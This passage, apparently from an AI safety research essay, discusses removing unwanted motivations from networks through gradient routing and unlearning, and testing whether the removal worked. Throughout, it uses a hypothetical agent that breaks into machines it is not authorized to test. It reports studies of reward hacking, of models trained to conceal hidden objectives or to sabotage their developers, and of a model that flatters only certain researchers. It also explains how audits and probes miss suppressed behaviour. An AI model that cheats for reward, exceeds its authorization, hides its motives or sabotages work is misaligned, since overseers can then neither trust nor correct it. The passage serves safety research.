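For example, suppose the agent finds a flaw in a machine it isn't allowed to test, and each part of its network adds something to the log-odds of breaking in. The removable part adds 6. During training, the agent breaks in 99.97% of the time if the retained part adds 2, and 98% of the time if it adds −2. The two networks look almost the same until the developers delete the removable part, when the rates fall to 88% and 12% respectively.

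This is a case of distribution shift, in which a system has to work in situations unlike those it was trained on. Cloud and colleagues see no reason to expect a remaining module to perform well in situations where a deleted module used to control behavior. The anchor updates in GRAFT reduce the problem by training the retained part alone, but Ward and colleagues acknowledge that an anchor environment with no opportunity to cheat may be hard to obtain. Training the security agent further under the original reward would not solve the problem, because it would reward unauthorized break-ins again.

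### Skills that share a direction

Two capabilities are entangled when the processing behind them overlaps. Cloud and colleagues found a clear case in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. They trained one only on the handwritten digits 5 to 9, but a new decoder could reconstruct 0 to 4 from its code just as well, with an average error of 0.08 for both groups. Leaving 0 to 4 out of the training data had not stopped the network from learning to encode them.

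Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, worked out what entanglement costs in a toy autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four numbers. Some features have to share directions there. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the direction of feature A, which developers want to keep, and that of feature B, which they want to remove. A linear edit that preserves A's direction exactly and eliminates B's has to amplify some other activations by a factor of at least

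$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

This is 1.25 when ρ is 0.6 and about 7 when ρ is 0.99. If A and B point in exactly opposite directions, no such edit exists. In that case, removing B's direction more than doubled the error on A.

Nearly opposite directions developed more often when A and B rarely occurred together, rising from 5% of training runs with independent features to 48% of runs with the strongest limit on co-occurrence. An honest solution and a cheat for the same problem also exclude each other, so an ordinary network might store them in nearly opposite directions, though this is a guess based on a toy model.

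Gradient routing may help because it assigns features to parts of the network before the network learns them. Cloud and colleagues claim only that it could ease the trade-off between removing one skill and keeping another. When they applied routing to a network that sorts photographs into 100 categories, the halves of its internal representation specialized, but accuracy fell significantly. Their quick checks suggested that routing caused the drop.

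### One motivation or many

A disposition may not be a single unit either. Shard theory, developed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, describes values as many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain contexts. Turner later worked on gradient routing and GRAFT. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke, and those thoughts grow into an influence towards friendship. Udell and Noosphere89 apply the same idea to artificial networks, where reinforcement makes a shard more likely to activate on similar inputs.

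On this view, the security agent might have one drive that activates at a login prompt and another that activates when someone is waiting for a report. Gradient routing could separate these drives, because different episodes reinforce them. Deleting the removable part should then stop break-ins in contexts where the monitor caught some, and in similar contexts, but a drive that developed in a very different context would remain.

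The alternative is an agent with one goal behind everything it does. Filan (2023) asked Pope in an interview whether superhuman AI would coherently pursue one objective or have a jumble of desires that depend on context. A commenter on *shard theory is it true for humans* accepts the theory for very basic reinforcement learning systems but wonders whether larger ones that run for longer will develop higher-level goals. One general drive may also be easier for training to find than many specialized ones.

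A single goal would be a serious problem for gradient routing. Suppose the security agent's only goal is to earn reward, and it both breaks in and writes honest reports for that reason. The monitor labels episodes by what the agent did, not why, so honest episodes would also reinforce the goal in the part the developers keep. Deleting the other part might make the agent less inclined to use the break-ins it knows, but it would cheat again once it discovered another way to earn reward. If the goal depended on processing throughout the network, deleting one part might change almost nothing or damage everything.

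The evidence for several context-dependent drives is mixed so far. The maze agent that pursued both the cheese and the corner fits this idea, and so does GRAFT's forget adapter, whose extra cheating mostly disappeared when the prompts looked different. But the agent that collected keys used the same channels for all its targets. These systems are small or narrowly trained, and a capable agent with a long training history could be organized differently.

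One way to test between the two accounts is to give the model an unfamiliar opportunity to cheat after deletion. If its drives depend on context, whether it cheats should depend mainly on how closely the situation resembles earlier ones. If its one goal is to get reward, it should cheat whenever it recognizes that cheating would get it reward.

### Hidden or gone?

Suppose the security agent stops breaking in after the deletion, at least while the developers are testing it. The motivation may still be present. The agent may be able to recognize the test and act on the motivation only without oversight, or another part of the network may be suppressing it.

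Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how poorly behaviour distinguishes suppression from absence, using facts instead of motivations. Kaleem taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birthplaces of invented people. Some copies were then trained to unlearn part of these facts while their lower layers stayed frozen, so those layers still encoded the facts. Kaleem compared them with copies that had never been taught those facts.

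Each test gave every fact a score. Kaleem calculated how often a random fact scored higher in one model than a random fact did in the other, counting ties as half. A result of 0.5 means the test does not distinguish the models, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Asking for the birthplaces gave results between 0.51 and 0.58. Tests that retrained the models or examined their internals gave results between 0.65 and 1.

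*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) also reports that unlearning methods can reduce a model's accuracy on the forgotten material to 0% while leaving that material fully restorable. So developers who delete part of a network need several kinds of evidence that the removal worked.

### Running the parts and decoding from them

The most direct test is to run each part alone. Ward and colleagues did this with their two adapters and found that the cheating came from the forget adapter, the part that can be removed. That adapter was enough to produce the behaviour, and the retained adapter did not produce it under the same conditions. But both adapters run on top of the original language model, so neither was tested entirely alone, and a tendency already in that model would affect both results.

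Decoding tests whether a supposedly empty part still contains the relevant information. Cloud and colleagues tested the autoencoder whose code they had tried to divide between the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from the half meant for 5 to 9. Its training could not change the code, so a good reconstruction of a 3 would show that information about 3s had remained in the wrong half. They repeated this under several conditions:

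| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with regularization | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only, separate decoders | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Routing only, one shared decoder | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Regularization only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A penalty on large activations, no routing, trained on 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and regularization, the new decoder produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without regularization and with a separate original decoder for each group, the new decoder reconstructed those digits nearly as well as the others, so routing alone had not localized anything useful. With a shared decoder and no regularization, the half was useless even for its own digits, so a decoding test should also check that the information that ought to be there is present.

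The last row shows that a penalty on large activations can produce much of the effect when the developers can separate all the data. Routing had the advantage of producing one network that could handle every digit.

Decoding tests can miss what survives unlearning. Kaleem applied an unlearning method called representation misdirection to the Qwen model. Probes then found no more trace of the targeted facts in its last layer than in a model that had never learned them. But the model relearned the facts faster than the original model had generalized from the same retraining, so something that helped with them must have survived.

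Decoding is also less suitable for testing whether a disposition has been removed. A security agent with no inclination to break in should still recognize a vulnerable machine so that it can report the flaw. A probe that detects this recognition has found a capability the developers wanted to keep.

### Trying to bring the behaviour back

A prompt can reveal a tendency that ordinary tests miss, as one encouraging cheating did on the Terminal Wrench tasks. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that even a small hint can be enough. A model that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors rarely produced the usual opening of an answer, but when the researchers supplied that opening, it usually completed the sentence with the correct name. A similar test would place the security agent partway through an unauthorized break-in and check whether it continues.

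Brief retraining tests whether the network can recover the behaviour faster than it could learn it from scratch. This needs a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour, because enough examples of break-ins would teach almost any capable agent to break in. It also needs tests where the behaviour should not appear, because an agent that becomes more reckless in general after retraining has not necessarily recovered a particular motivation. In Samanta and colleagues' toy autoencoder, for example, restoring one setting made the output for the suppressed feature B again distinguish inputs with B from inputs without it, though imperfectly. A cruder repair also made that output larger, but the output then responded more strongly to feature A than to B.

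Comparison with a model that never had the behaviour can also reveal excessive suppression, because a model that never learned an answer should not give it an especially low probability. The version of GPT-2 that never learned Kaleem's facts gave the right city an average log-probability of −9. Versions that had unlearned the facts gave averages between −28 and −46, although general damage explains part of the difference.

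The GRAFT model that never cheated on Terminal Wrench may be a similar case, since a model trained on perfectly filtered data still cheated under the same prompt. This resistance to cheating may be useful, but developers would want to know whether it holds in other contexts.

New environments help answer that question. Ward and colleagues ran their HumanEval and LeetCode tests on the alternatives to GRAFT as well:

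| Training | Cheating on HumanEval | Cheating on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| No intervention | 29.2% | 62.9% |
| Penalty for flagged cheating | 7.4% | 39.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 24.8% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | 3.0% | 24.5% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Anchor environment only | 0.7% | 8.8% |

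The GRAFT model was the only one trained on the arithmetic game that did not cheat more than the original model on these new problems. This is stronger evidence of removal than a low cheating rate in the arithmetic game alone. But the model trained only on GRAFT's anchor problems cheated even less, so the anchors may account for some of GRAFT's advantage.

### Auditing for hidden objectives

All these tests depend on the developers knowing what to look for. In an alignment audit, investigators have to discover a model's unwanted behaviour without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams found a reward-hacking objective that other researchers had trained a model to conceal.

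AuditBench makes such exercises repeatable. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and additional training not to confess it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which had another model write many passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the audited model's internals helped with some models but did worse than ordinary conversation on those trained most strongly not to confess.

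One hidden behaviour resembles a motivation that depends on oversight. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. When the agent had the model write user messages, the model wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

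Auditors who rely on averages can also miss rare misbehaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at the company. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. A person who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so this is an easier test than developers would need for a model that conceals its motives.

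Localization gives auditors a version of the same model that should fail the audit, which they usually lack. They can audit the network with the removable part on, to check that their method detects the unwanted motivation, and then repeat the audit with the part off. Suppose an audit detects the motivation 22% of the time with the part on, about the average for the hardest group of models in AuditBench. If deleting the part changed nothing, ten independent audits would all miss the motivation about 8% of the time, and twenty would all miss it less than 1% of the time. If deletion only weakened the motivation, though, it would be harder to detect, and repeating the audit won't help if it always misses the same clue.

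Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours from narrow training may be easier to detect than motivations that develop more diffusely. A study of localization should therefore include models trained in several ways, some with a motivation known to be present but suppressed. If an audit or a probe can't distinguish models with the suppressed motivation from models that never had it, a clean result after deletion is little evidence that the motivation is gone.

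### Controls for a convincing study

Showing that a motivation has gone doesn't show that gradient routing removed it. A convincing study needs controls for other explanations:

- **Routing switched off.** The researchers should train the same network on the same data, let every example update both parts, and still delete one part, as Ward and colleagues did in the arithmetic game.
- **Placebos.** When a direction in the network's activations determines the routing, researchers should try an irrelevant direction too, since one about vampires and werewolves once worked as well as the intended one. When a monitor determines it, they could assign the same number of flags at random.
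- **Tuned simple alternatives.** Early stopping, penalties and inoculation prompts should get as much tuning as the new method, using only labels that developers would have in practice.
- **Realistic label errors.** The monitor should miss whole kinds of bad behaviour, not just a random sample of it, and should wrongly flag some good work.
- **Several seeds.** Before deletion, Ward and colleagues' eight GRAFT models cheated on an average of 39.6% of LeetCode problems, with a standard deviation of 15.1 percentage points. A single run could easily have shown 25% or 55%.
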